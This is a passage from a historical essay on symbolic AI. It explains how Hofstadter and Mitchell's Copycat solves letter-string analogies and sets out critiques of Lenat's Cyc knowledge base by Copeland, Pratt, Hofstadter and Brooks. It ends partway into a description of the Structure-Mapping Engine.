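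One advantage of a tiny domain is that little of a program's knowledge goes unexamined. Someone who sees the word "plants" in Cyc's frame for irrigation may assume the program knows what plants are like, when it has only a few slots about them. People don't make that kind of assumption about the letter c in Copycat. The program has about 60 concepts, so anyone who suspects that an answer came from a convenient fact can check them all.

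Researchers can also inspect every choice the program makes. Copycat draws its structures on the screen as it builds them, so an observer can see when it changes its description of a string. For her dissertation, Mitchell disabled parts of the program one at a time in what she called lesion experiments. Such experiments are harder to interpret in a large system, where a missing fact and a faulty mechanism can produce the same mistake.

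Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, compared their letter strings to the idealised problems of physics and called the domain a "frictionless" world. Physicists leave out friction to see a law more clearly, but they can put it back and still predict how a block will slide. A mechanism that works with 60 concepts may fail with many thousands, and letter puzzles alone cannot show whether it will.

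### Concepts that move closer together

Hofstadter and Mitchell called Copycat's long-term memory the Slipnet. It is a network in which each concept has a node, and links join related concepts. The length of a link determines how easily the program can replace one concept with the other. Four of the links matter especially for xyz:

```
leftmost   ---- opposite ----  rightmost
left       ---- opposite ----  right
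first      ---- opposite ----  last
successor  ---- opposite ----  predecessor
```

"First" and "last" here mean the first and last letters of the alphabet. All four links have the label "opposite", which is also a node in the network.

Every node has an activation, a number that rises when the program finds an instance of the concept in the puzzle and decays otherwise. An active node passes some activation to its neighbours, more to near ones than distant ones. When "opposite" becomes active, all four links shorten. If the program has replaced "leftmost" with "rightmost", for example, it becomes more likely to replace "successor" with "predecessor" too. The links lengthen again as the activation of "opposite" decays. The program keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it starts every puzzle with the same network.

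Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, which is greater for concepts that are harder to see directly in a situation. "Successor" is deeper than the letter a, and "opposite" is deeper still. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so they keep influencing the run once the program finds them. They also resist slippage more, because Hofstadter and Mitchell thought good analogies preserve what is deep and let superficial details change.

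Hofstadter and Mitchell set each concept's depth by hand, giving high values to those that, in their experience, kept turning up in different situations and led to the best insights. Copycat therefore contains expert judgement about which ideas are likely to be useful, as well as facts about the alphabet. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that reasoning strategies are themselves knowledge.

### Codelets and temperature

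The program works on a puzzle in the Workspace, its short-term memory. At first this contains only the three strings, with the identity of each letter and markers for the letters at the ends. The program then adds structures of several kinds:

- a description, such as "z is the last letter of the alphabet";
- a bond between neighbouring letters, such as "b is the successor of a";
- a group, such as abc treated as a single run of successors;
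- a bridge between letters or groups that play corresponding roles in two strings, such as c and z, which are both rightmost;
- a rule for the change from abc to abd, such as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".

Many of these structures exclude one another. The program can treat b as the successor of a or a as the predecessor of b, but it cannot use both bonds at once. Each structure has a strength, which depends on the concepts involved and on how well the structure fits those around it. When two structures conflict, the program usually keeps the stronger one.

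Copycat builds structures using small pieces of code called codelets, each of which performs one tiny task. No central procedure decides what to build next. To bond b and c, for example, one codelet proposes the bond, another estimates how well it would fit, and a third builds it. The process can stop at any stage if the proposal looks poor. Some codelets look for any kind of relation. Others look for instances of one particular concept, and the Slipnet adds these when that concept is active, so a program that has found several successor bonds will soon look for more.

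Codelets wait in a pool, each with a number called its urgency, and the program picks the next one to run in a lottery weighted by urgency. Suppose that 60 codelets with an urgency of 1 each support one way of describing a string, and a single codelet with an urgency of 30 supports another. The probability that the next codelet comes from the 60 is 60/90, or two thirds. If the program instead always ran the most urgent codelet first, and new urgent ones kept arriving, the 60 might never run.

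Hofstadter and Mitchell called the resulting search a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many possibilities at once, doing little computation on each at first, and runs more codelets on those that pass the early checks.

The temperature, a number from 0 to 100, controls how strongly such weights affect the program's choices. It starts at 100, when the Workspace has no structure, falls as strong and compatible structures accumulate, and rises again if they break up. If one letter is twice as prominent as another, a codelet favours it by 2 to 1 at a middling temperature, by much more at a low one, and hardly at all at a high one. Raising the weights to a power has the same kind of effect. With weights of 2 and 1, a power of 0 gives even odds, a power of 1 gives 2 to 1, and a power of 4 gives 16 to 1.

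Copycat begins by trying many things almost at random and becomes more selective as a consistent description forms. A variable called temperature controls this randomness, and its value depends on how well the current structures fit together. Some neural networks already used a similar variable in a technique called simulated annealing, but there the temperature falls on a fixed schedule.

In their 1989 paper *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter supported this design with a result about slot machines. John Holland, who co-supervised Mitchell's dissertation, had studied a gambler playing two machines with unknown payout rates. The best strategy is to keep trying both, but to increasingly favour the one that seems better as evidence comes in. Mitchell and Hofstadter took this as support for their belief that human perception works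 similarly.

The result shows at most that such a strategy is sensible. The payout rates in Holland's problem do not depend on the gambler, whereas the promise of a half-finished description in Copycat depends on formulas that the program's designers wrote. Experiments on people would be needed to show whether they search this way.

### What xyz changes to

If abc changes to abd, almost everyone says that ijk changes to ijl. They describe the change as replacing the rightmost letter by its successor, and the same rule works for ijk. Mitchell and Hofstadter's 1989 paper follows one run of Copycat on xyz, where the rule fails:

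1. The temperature is 100. Codelets match the a and b of abc with the same letters in abd, and the change from c to d activates "successor".
2. A codelet builds a bridge from c to z because both are rightmost, and the temperature falls to 76. Another codelet has proposed a predecessor bond from z back to y. Because "successor" is already active, a successor bond from y to z soon takes its place.
3. The program groups abc and then xyz as runs of successors from left to right. Bridges join a to x, b to y and c to z. It has the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and since every letter has the same role in both strings, it can use the rule unchanged. The temperature is almost 0.
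4. The program tries to replace z by its successor and fails, because z has none. The temperature jumps to 100.
5. At this temperature even strong structures break easily, and the bridge from a to x disappears. Because z caused the failure, its node becomes highly active. Activation spreads from z to "last", and from "last" to "first".
6. After several useless attempts, a codelet proposes a bridge between a and z. One is the first letter of the alphabet and the other is the last, and they stand at opposite ends of their strings. The bridge therefore requires two slippages, from "first" to "last" and from "leftmost" to "rightmost".
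7. The new bridge favours reading xyz from right to left, starting at z, just as abc starts at a. In that direction, each letter is the predecessor of the one before it. Codelets rebuild the bonds to match, and the temperature falls to 60.
8. The program now matches c with x and groups xyz as a run of predecessors. The temperature falls further as rival structures lose out, and the program translates the rule:

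```
replace the rightmost letter by its successor
                 |                      |
replace the leftmost  letter by its predecessor
```

The leftmost letter of xyz is x, and its predecessor is w, so the answer is wyz. On this view the two strings are mirror images, with abc at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz at the end.

The program's designers had put the link between the opposites "first" and "last" into the Slipnet, but the program had to discover that the link was relevant. The failure at z made that discovery possible. The same slippages would turn ijk into hjk, which hardly anyone would accept, because nothing about ijk suggests reading it backwards.

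A rule can also seem inadequate even when it can be applied. In an example from Hofstadter and Mitchell, aabc changes to aabd, and the task is to change ijkk in the same way. The literal rule gives ijkl, but this ignores the doubled k, so many people treat kk as a unit and answer ijll. Others also notice the doubled a and match aa with kk, at the opposite end of the other string. They then match c with i and usually answer hjkk, which requires the same two changes to the rule as the answer wyz.

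Most people give neither wyz nor any other answer that Copycat can reach when they first see the xyz puzzle. They continue from z to a and answer xya. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately ruled this out because they wanted to study how people recover when an obvious approach fails. The main answers that they discussed are these:

| Answer | Reasoning | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| xya | The alphabet starts again after z | Most people |
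| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d | People and Copycat |
| xyz | Replace every c by d, although there is no c | Copycat |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor | Copycat |
| xyy | Take z's predecessor because it has no successor | People |
| xy | Remove z | People |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor | Some people and, rarely, Copycat |

The answer yyz changes the first letter instead of the last but still uses the successor, while xyy changes the last letter but uses the predecessor. Both avoid the problem that z has no successor. The answer wyz makes both changes, and both follow from reading the string backward, which is why many people find it more satisfying even if they did not think of it themselves.

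### Results over repeated runs

Copycat makes thousands of weighted random choices, so it can give different answers to the same puzzle. Mitchell and Hofstadter reported in 1989 that it rarely answered wyz, and that xyd, xyz and yyz were all more common. On most runs, it either never built the bridge from a to z or destroyed it soon afterwards. They gave no counts, so the published run shows that Copycat can reach wyz, but not how often.

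Mitchell's 2001 paper includes counts of Copycat's answers to another puzzle, in which abc changes to abd and the program must change mrrjjj in the same way. Most people change the letters in the last group to the next letter and answer mrrkkk. Someone who notices that the groups have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, a sequence like abc, can instead increase the last length to 4 and answer mrrjjjj. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. The other 253 runs produced other answers, including rare ones such as mrrddd.

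The rarer answer, mrrjjjj, had a lower average final temperature than mrrkkk, at 21 compared with 43. In about 650 runs that Mitchell and Hofstadter reported in 1990, the averages were 14 and 42. They interpreted an answer's frequency as a measure of how obvious it was, and a low final temperature as a sign that the program had found a coherent analogy. On this interpretation, Copycat usually found the obvious answer but rated the subtler one more highly.

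Hofstadter and Mitchell had not planned to use the temperature as a rating and only later realised they could. This makes the result more interesting than if they had designed a score to favour mrrjjjj. But they had chosen the conceptual depths and strength formulas, which both affect the temperature, so its agreement with their preferences is weak evidence that mrrjjjj is better by any independent standard.

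On simpler puzzles, the more frequent answer can also have the lower temperature. Programmers who call themselves fargonauts wrote a Python version of Copycat, and its documentation includes sample output from ten runs on ppqqrr. Six runs gave ppqqss, with an average temperature of 23.4, and four gave ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3.

One run on mrrjjj shows how the program came to use a concept that had seemed irrelevant. Within the first 225 codelets, one happened to record that rr had a length of 2. Nothing else used this, and the activation of "length" decayed. Later, after grouping rr and jjj, the program took the unlikely step of treating the single m as a group too. The length of this group made "length" active again. Codelets then found the sequence 1, 2, 3 and matched it with abc, and the run ended at a temperature of 11. If the program had listed the relevant concepts at the start,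 it would probably have omitted length, and giving every concept equal attention would have wasted most of its effort.

Mitchell and Hofstadter warned against comparing these frequencies strictly with people's answers, because they were not trying to model how people solve letter puzzles in particular. They thought it more important that the program could produce bizarre answers, such as drrjjj, but almost never did. This is a looser test than matching human frequencies, and it makes the model harder to refute. Mitchell did compare Copycat with people in her dissertation, using many variants of the main puzzles.

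### Tabletop, Letter Spirit and Metacat

Numbo, a program for arithmetic puzzles such as making 114 from 11, 20, 7, 1 and 6, was an early sign to the group that the design could work beyond letters. Swaine remarked that Numbo and Jumbo could almost be the same program applied to different domains.

Tabletop, which Hofstadter developed with Robert French between 1984 and 1991, applied the idea of corresponding roles to objects on a café table. Swaine traced the idea to the Runcible Spoon, a coffeehouse in Bloomington, Indiana, where Hofstadter would do something with the cups and spoons on his side of the table and ask his companion to "do the same thing". The companion's side often had different objects in a different arrangement, so the companion had to decide which of them played the same role.

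Hofstadter also described possible programs for larger domains, with questions such as "What is the Vatican City of Indiana?" To answer that, a program would need many facts about Indiana and the Vatican, the kind of knowledge that Lenat's staff were entering.

Letter Spirit required a program to create letters as well as recognise them. Its domain is the 26 lowercase letters, drawn with short straight strokes on a small grid. Given a few letters in one style, the program should work out what they have in common and design the rest to match. Each new letter must still be recognisable, but an unusual style may conflict with the shape that makes a letter an f or a t. Gary McGraw worked on the project first, and Rehling (2001) continued it for his dissertation.

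Marshall (1999) returned to letter strings with *Metacat*, which added to Copycat a memory of past episodes and a way of monitoring its own behaviour. Mitchell considered such self-watching essential for a general model of high-level perception, but it proved difficult to develop. In an overview written roughly 30 years after its first projects, Hofstadter's group said it had worked on self-watching for at least a decade and was "still only at the very beginning of it".

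Mitchell wrote in 2001 that the success of Tabletop and Letter Spirit supported her belief that the architecture would work in more realistic situations, but that this had yet to be shown. She thought a major step would be a program for Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver must find what distinguishes one set of pictures from another. Harry Foundalis worked on such a program, Phaeaco, from 1995 to 2005, and the group reported that it sometimes did well and sometimes failed hilariously.

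Mitchell (2021) noted in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that other researchers later used similar designs for music and image recognition. People could therefore build programs for new domains around the architecture, but it did not enable any one program to move between domains. Mitchell acknowledged that Copycat's designers had built its concepts by hand, that the program could not learn new ones, and that its many settings were somewhat ad hoc. She also pointed out that Copycat receives the two situations it has to compare. The listener in her story about the late flight had to find a similar episode in memory, and Copycat has no mechanism for doing that.

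## Objections to the large knowledge base, 1990–2001

To answer a question, Cyc had to find the few relevant assertions among hundreds of thousands, a search through memory that Copycat's designers had left out. Some critics doubted that Cyc could do this, or that so many assertions would make sense together. Others thought that a store of facts was the wrong foundation for intelligence.

In 1990 Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, Cyc's technical director, published a long description of the project in their book *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. They put its chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed several reviews of the book in 1993, and the bibliographic database dblp lists a 26-page reply by Guha and Lenat. In one of the reviews, Elkan and Greiner (1993) asked how anyone might validate claims about Cyc's performance.

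Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examined Cyc's logic in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). He expected little from the project, but warned that it might fail because the work was too hard, which would not show whether a machine could think by manipulating symbols.

### What gold is

An ontology is an account of what kinds of thing exist and how they are related. Cyc's staff needed one before they could write assertions, so they had to decide, for example, what kind of thing a substance is. Lenat and Guha identified a substance with the set of all its instances, so that gold is the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on.

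In mathematics, a set with different members is a different set. Copeland pointed out that substances do not behave this way, since one more gold ring in the world would not make gold a different substance. If gold were the set of all gold things, and all the gold in the universe vanished except his gold teeth, gold would become the same thing as the set of his gold teeth. Sets are also timeless, whereas einsteinium, an artificial element, came into existence in the twentieth century.

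Another of Copeland's examples is closer to everyday reasoning. If gold is valuable, then his belt buckle, which is made of an alloy, would have been valuable had it been gold. But the buckle is not in the set of gold things, so a statement about every member of that set implies nothing about the buckle.

Cyc's builders had already explained why they did not try to settle such questions. Lenat wrote in 1995 that time, causality and substances had troubled philosophers for four millennia, and that his group had instead written microtheories that together covered the common cases. David Whitten likewise wrote in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (1996) that Cyc's staff did not claim that they or the system had a unified theory of time and space.

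This answer deals with the buckle fairly well. An inference engine can assume in a temporary context that the buckle is gold, apply the rule that gold things are valuable, and reach the right conclusion without using the set. Cyc also contained the assertion that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table, which covers most of what people need to know about substances in daily life.

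The answer works less well for a gold nugget with quartz in it. If the nugget is an instance of gold, it should also be an instance of quartz, and a program that applies the rules for both could conclude that it melts at two different temperatures. If only the pure gold inside counts as an instance, someone must decide how many instances there are when a thin layer of quartz divides the gold. Copeland thought such mistakes would do little harm while the knowledge base was small but more as it grew.

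Lenat later argued that a poor choice of categories only makes a knowledge base longer. On a visit to Tokyo in 1986 he had seen the ontology of EDR, the Japanese dictionary project, whose first division was between things with souls and things without. Large trees had souls and small trees did not, so its builders had to state twice that trees need water. This is a good reply when a category is missing, because builders can make up for it by repeating facts, but it doesn't help when a category leads to false conclusions, as the mixed nugget might.

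Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had complained about the time allowed for this work on ontology. In 1991 *Artificial Intelligence* published an expanded version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", followed by Smith's reply, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopaedia". In a sentence that Copeland quotes without discussing Smith's reasons, Smith wrote that Lenat's group did not think ontology was already solved, but proposed to accomplish in a modest time "what others spend lives on". Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that ontology had taken up most of the project's first five years. Whether that was enough depends on the goal. Cyc needed an account of substance that rarely gave wrong answers, whereas philosophers who spend their lives on the subject want one without counterexamples.

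### Causes and the loaded gun

Cyc recorded causes by attaching the label "causal" to if-then statements such as "if there is water in the fuel, the engine misfires." Copeland objected that nothing in the system explained what the label meant.

Standard logic makes this worse, because "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and is therefore true whenever Y is true. Since everyone dies, "if you eat eggs Benedict again, you will die" and "if you don't eat eggs Benedict again, you will die" are both true.

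Copeland applied this to a french fry squashed by Freddie's fork. Dan's foot would also have squashed it. Because the fry is squashed, the statement "if Dan's foot came down on the fry, the fry was squashed" is true. The statement also seems to deserve the causal label, since a foot is the right kind of thing to squash a french fry. A program that reasons backwards from the squashed fry could then conclude that Dan's foot squashed it.

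In practice, Cyc's staff attached the label to general rules by hand and would not have attached it to this one. But this means the staff judged what causes what, and the program stored only the result.

The label mattered because Guha used it to solve a well-known puzzle, the Yale shooting problem. In Copeland's version, an assassin loads a gun while Freda is alive, waits two minutes and shoots her in the head. The knowledge base contains three assertions:

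- A living person who is shot in the head with a loaded gun dies.
- A loaded gun normally stays loaded until someone fires it.
- A living person normally stays alive.

People conclude that Freda is dead. A program can reach the same conclusion by assuming that the gun stayed loaded, which makes Freda's death an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. But it can also assume that Freda stayed alive and conclude that the gun became unloaded while the assassin waited. Each conclusion requires exactly one exception, so the program can't choose between them by counting exceptions.

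Guha proposed that Cyc should choose the version of events with the fewest changes left unexplained by causal statements. The statement that being shot with a loaded gun causes people to die explains Freda's death. If no causal statement explains the unloading of the gun, Cyc correctly concludes that Freda is dead.

Copeland replied that this works only if the knowledge base lacks the common-sense assertion that removing the bullets causes a gun to be unloaded. Once someone enters it, a causal statement covers each of the changes and the program is stuck again. This is awkward for Cyc, whose builders expected more knowledge to improve its reasoning.

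Copeland thought the two changes were completely symmetrical, because the story mentions neither a shot from a loaded gun nor anyone removing bullets. But the story does mention a shot. If the gun stayed loaded, the story contains everything needed to kill Freda. If it was unloaded, the program would have to add someone who took the bullets out. A method that checked whether the cause had occurred would get this case right. Copeland's example defeats Guha's method as he describes it, but it does not show that Cyc could never have had a better one.

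According to Copeland, Cyc's general inference mechanism was sure to find a conclusion only when every statement involved was a Horn clause, which is roughly an if-then rule with a single definite conclusion. "Either X caused Y or Z caused Y" is not a Horn clause, so a program that contained it might fail to conclude that something caused Y, although any person would see this at once. Lenat had knowingly accepted this kind of incompleteness.

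### Contradictions

Copeland showed in how few steps ordinary logic leads from a contradiction to any conclusion at all. Suppose a knowledge base contains some statement A and also its opposite, and let W stand for "the world ended ten minutes ago":

```
1.  A                          in the knowledge base
2.  not A                      in the knowledge base
3.  not (not A and not W)      from 1
4.  W                          from 2 and 3
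```

Line 3 follows because A is true, so "not A" and "not W" cannot both be true. But "not A" is true by line 2, so "not W" is false, which means the world ended ten minutes ago.

Cyc had two ways to deal with a contradiction it found. It could trace the conflicting conclusions back to their premises and reject a premise that the staff had marked as less reliable. If that failed, it compared the two arguments using general preferences, such as favoring the shorter one. Copeland observed that shorter arguments are no more likely to be right, and that the absurd argument above has only two steps.

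When neither method settled the conflict, the system had to stop and wait for a person, set aside every assertion involved, or carry on regardless. Lenat and Feigenbaum recommended something close to carrying on. They wrote in 1991 that a very large knowledge base probably could not be consistent as a whole, and that finding an inconsistency was only slightly worse than reaching a dead end in a search. They pictured the knowledge base as a set of "independently supported buttes", or isolated hills, so that an inconsistency in one would not undermine the others.

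Copeland answered that this looked like quicksand. Cyc was supposed to let knowledge from one field help with problems in another, so a false conclusion from one butte could be used in all the others. He thought it would be dangerous to keep running such a system if it contained a contradiction that could not be removed, and gave missiles as an example.

Microtheories were Cyc's main protection against contradictions. The newspaper reporter Michael Hiltzik noted in *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001) that they let Cyc contain both the assertion that Dracula was a vampire and the assertion that vampires do not exist. Microtheories handled contradictions that the staff noticed and separated, but not those created when two people unknowingly entered conflicting assertions in the same context.

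Copeland took his examples from Lenat and Guha's publications and reported no test of the running program. His proof shows what could follow from a contradiction, but an incomplete inference engine that searches only for answers to a user's question may never complete the derivation. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford who did try the program, had almost the opposite problem, because it often gave no answer.

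### The cost of searching

Whitten estimated that by the mid-1990s the knowledge base held about 400,000 significant assertions, of which fewer than 30,000 were if-then rules. Lenat's figure for the same period was about a million. The figures differ partly because of what was counted, and Lenat considered the exact number unimportant. He gave the example of the thousand or so occupations in Cyc, for which the staff had entered one assertion that different occupations are usually unconnected, plus a thousand of the form "surgeons are doctors". They could instead have entered about a million such as "surgeons are rarely masons", which would have made the knowledge base look much larger without adding any knowledge.

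General assertions save space but leave more for the inference engine to work out, and that work can grow faster than the knowledge base. Lenat and Feigenbaum had counted a trillion possible pairs among a million entries. By the same method, 400,000 assertions form 160 billion pairs, while the 1.4 million that Hiltzik reported for 2001 form almost 2 trillion, or about 12 times as many pairs from 3.5 times as many assertions.

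Most pairs of assertions are unrelated, and Cyc did not try them all. Whitten described the assertions as a sea, with strings running from each concept to every assertion it appears in. To answer a question about masons, the engine could follow the strings from "mason" and ignore the rest. This helps less with a concept such as "person", which appears in a great many assertions.

Each additional step in a chain of reasoning multiplies the possibilities again. If ten assertions apply at each step, there are 100 chains of two steps and 100,000 chains of five. Working out that Wellington outlived Napoleon takes about five steps. Cyc's special-purpose procedures shortened many common chains, and its microtheories let the engine ignore irrelevant contexts. Users could also limit how long the engine ran, how deeply it searched and how many answers it looked for.

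These measures kept the program usable, but when a search ended without an answer, the user could not tell whether the knowledge was missing or the engine had stopped too soon.

Researchers disagreed about the main difficulty in building large knowledge bases. In 1995 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence held a panel, which included Lenat, called "Very Large Knowledge Bases: Architecture vs Engineering". The title contrasts the design of such a system with the labour of building it. Cyc's staff had spent most of their time on that labour, but a larger knowledge base also made greater demands on the design.

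### Pratt's session with Cyc

Pratt visited the project in 1994 and spent two and a half hours with the program while a Cyc engineer supervised. (Hiltzik's article gives the year as 1984, when the project had just begun.) Pratt was impressed by how it found inconsistencies between databases. Lenat's article describes the same kind of application, which could detect that a personnel table listed someone as hired before they were born.

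Pratt then tried common-sense questions, such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?" He told Hiltzik that the system seemed to get tied up searching its database for relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he said, because it had no mechanism for finding specific facts. Cycorp, which took over the project in 1995, later told him that its programmers had fixed this.

Pratt also wrote a report on the visit. The programmer Hal Finney summarised it on a mailing list in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001). His summary lists things that Cyc contained alongside closely related ones that it lacked:

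| In the knowledge base | Missing |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

The table suggests that missing knowledge was a problem as well as searching. If Cyc did not contain the actual sizes of the planets, no mechanism could have found the size of the Earth. The gap about bread was more general, since according to Finney the program contained no statement that food and drink are normally different things. One such assertion would have covered bread, cheese and every other food, just as one assertion had separated the thousand occupations.

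Lenat's staff could fill any such gap in minutes once someone pointed it out. But they had worked for ten years to find out what people leave unsaid, and a visitor still found basic omissions in an afternoon. A single session could not show what proportion of common sense was missing, but it gave reason to doubt that the staff could tell.

Pratt had prepared a long list of harder questions that he never got to ask. *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000), a student paper from the University of New Mexico, quotes one in which Dick is 2 inches taller than Harry and 3 inches shorter than Tom. The program would have had to work out the height difference between Tom and Harry and say whether Tom could be taller than himself. Pratt concluded that his expectations had been too high. He also called for more objective measures of progress, an issue Elkan and Greiner had raised the year before.

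In a newsgroup discussion that followed Whitten's FAQ in 1996, John Nagle drew a harsher conclusion from Pratt's report. He thought Cyc did about what one would expect of an expert system with a few hundred thousand rules. In his view, it gave a good answer when the rules easily yielded one and otherwise gave none, and he saw no sign that having so many rules had produced a deeper understanding. This directly challenged the idea that a program learns faster the more knowledge it contains, although Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that effect only beyond the knowledge threshold, which Cyc had not reached.

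Cycorp could point to better results by 2001. Hiltzik described a demonstration in which an engineer told the program that they would discuss anthrax, and it asked whether he meant the heavy metal band, the bacterium or the disease. When he asked whether the bacterium was toxic to people, it interpreted "people" as human beings, not *People* magazine. The company also cited a test that the Pentagon ran in July 1998. The teams behind Cyc and a dozen other AI systems each programmed in 300 pages of difficult material, and the systems then answered complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc outscored all the others combined.

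Finney accepted the result and saw no conflict with what Pratt had found, because the Pentagon had supplied the facts and Cyc was good at combining facts once people had entered them. The result did not show whether the program already contained what everyone knows. Finney also doubted that a knowledge base three times as large as in 1994 would have made much difference to Pratt's questions. He could find no later visit by an outside examiner, which he took as a bad sign.

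Another subscriber to the list thought this was unfair to Cyc. The subscriber argued that Pratt could create objective measures himself if he wanted them, and that if the project succeeded, other researchers would have to explain why they had not helped. Finney replied that nobody could know in advance which approach would work.

Much later, in *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examined thousands of test questions that Cycorp had generated from Cyc. He wrote that they mostly illustrated a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques". The questions reflect only the parts of Cyc that its staff used to make them, but his description is close to Nagle's.

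### Facts and judgement

Hofstadter objected to Cyc's premise, regardless of how well the system performed. He told Hiltzik in 2001 that he did not believe intelligence was founded on having vast numbers of facts about the world. "Intelligence is about making decisions based on imperfect knowledge and among partially good choices," he said.

Cyc's builders could reply that their system did make such decisions, since it weighed arguments from assertions that were true only by default. But it applied the same preferences, such as the one for shorter arguments, to every problem. In Copycat, the importance of a concept changes during a run, so "opposite" matters in the xyz puzzle only after the obvious answer has failed.

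Hofstadter's description of intelligence fits one of Pratt's complaints. People who hear "Can people run?" do not search through everything they know about people, and adding facts to a program does not by itself help it find the relevant ones. The description fits Pratt's other complaint less well, because a program with no information about how people eat and drink could not work out that bread is not a drink, however good its judgement. Copycat avoids this problem because its designers gave it every concept its puzzles require.

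### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected Lenat and Hofstadter's shared assumption that one can build or study intelligence in a program without a body. His paper "Intelligence without Representation" appeared in 1991 in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* as Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper and Smith's reply. Brooks wanted to start with simple robots that coped with the real world and add abilities one at a time, testing the complete robot before adding the next.

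Brooks built the robots in layers, each connecting sensors to movement. In one early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each lower layer kept working by itself unless a higher one overrode it. The robot had no central store of facts and no overall plan. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again at a doorway does not need a description of it.

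Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Its arm moved until the hand's two fingers were on either side of a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm drew back whenever the hand had closed on something. The hand received no signal that the arm had found a can, so if a person put a can into the hand, Herbert took it and carried on as usual.

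Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, and comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He concluded that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones are in place. This is weak evidence about engineering, because how long something took to evolve need not match how hard it is to build.

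Brooks objected that researchers who wrote knowledge by hand did the hard part themselves and left the program only the easy part. A program might contain the statements that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on a chair. A programmer who writes them has already ignored the chair's colour, the angle of view and everything else that makes chairs hard to recognise. Brooks thought this abstraction was the essence of intelligence. Hofstadter criticised AI programs on much the same grounds.

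Whitten's FAQ shows how far Cyc was from meeting this objection. Asked what a robot with a radio link to Cyc could do, Whitten answered that the program had no sensors and no representation of its own position, and that few of its assertions were in a form suited to controlling movement in real time. The knowledge base contained enough about space for a robot to navigate, but someone would first have to write assertions connecting sensor readings to that knowledge. Brooks considered making that connection the main problem. Lenat regarded the insistence on a physical body as a kind of mysticism, and many of Cyc's intended uses, such as checking personnel records, did not require a body.

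Brooks's argument also counts against microdomains. Copycat receives letters that are already identified, and its designers chose the possible relations between them. Brooks warned that researchers who simplify the world tend to build parts that fail without the simplification. Hofstadter's group could answer that their program still has to select a description of each string, which is a form of perception even if it doesn't include recognising the letters. Only programs that started from raw images could show whether the same mechanism works on them.

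Herbert's success with cans provides little evidence about the knowledge Lenat wanted. A robot can check a doorway by looking at it again, but it can't learn about Napoleon's death or what a patient may be hiding that way. Brooks expected to handle such knowledge by adding more layers to his robots, which in 1991 did roughly what insects do.

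## Does a program for a tiny domain show anything? The dispute of 1992–1998

Hofstadter's group shared Brooks's complaint that researchers do the difficult abstraction themselves and leave the program the easy part. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) applied this complaint to programs that modelled scientific discovery or analogies between real situations. David Chalmers, later known as a philosopher of mind, was a doctoral student in the group, and Robert French had developed Tabletop with Hofstadter. The three argued that people had written the descriptions these programs worked on and had already removed everything irrelevant. If they were right, a program about planets or heat could be working in a domain as small as Copycat's without anyone noticing.

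### Data that people had already selected

One of their targets was BACON, a program by Pat Langley and colleagues that rediscovered scientific laws from numbers. Among them was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. BACON searches for a combination of two quantities that stays constant. If the quantities rise together, it tries dividing one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it tries multiplying them. Three imaginary planets are enough to show how this works:

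| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two terms as well. The product, D³/P², is 1 for every planet, so the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

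The arithmetic is correct, but someone had to give BACON only these two columns, whereas Kepler had to find out which quantities were worth comparing. Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, agreed with this criticism and thought any beginning physics student could derive the law from the same data. They compared the mistake to begging the question, and noted that John Koza had discussed a similar problem in AM and EURISKO.

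Chalmers and colleagues also rejected the possible defense that a separate module will one day select the data for such programs, because they held that describing and comparing cannot be separated even in principle. In extracts that Moson collected in *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*, they grant that people probably have one rich description of DNA in long-term memory, but point out that different analogies draw on very different parts of it. Someone who compares DNA with a zipper thinks of two strands separating, while someone who compares it with a computer program thinks of instructions. A module that had to describe DNA before the comparison was known would have to include everything or risk omitting what the comparison needed.

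### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

They mainly criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner developed in the 1980s. It implements Gentner's theory that an analogy carries a system of relations from a familiar situation, the base, to a less familiar one, the target.

A standard example compares water flowing from a beaker into a vial with heat flowing from hot coffee into an ice cube. In a simplified version, SME receives these two descriptions:

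```
Water (base)
  cause( greater(pressure(beaker), pressure(vial)),
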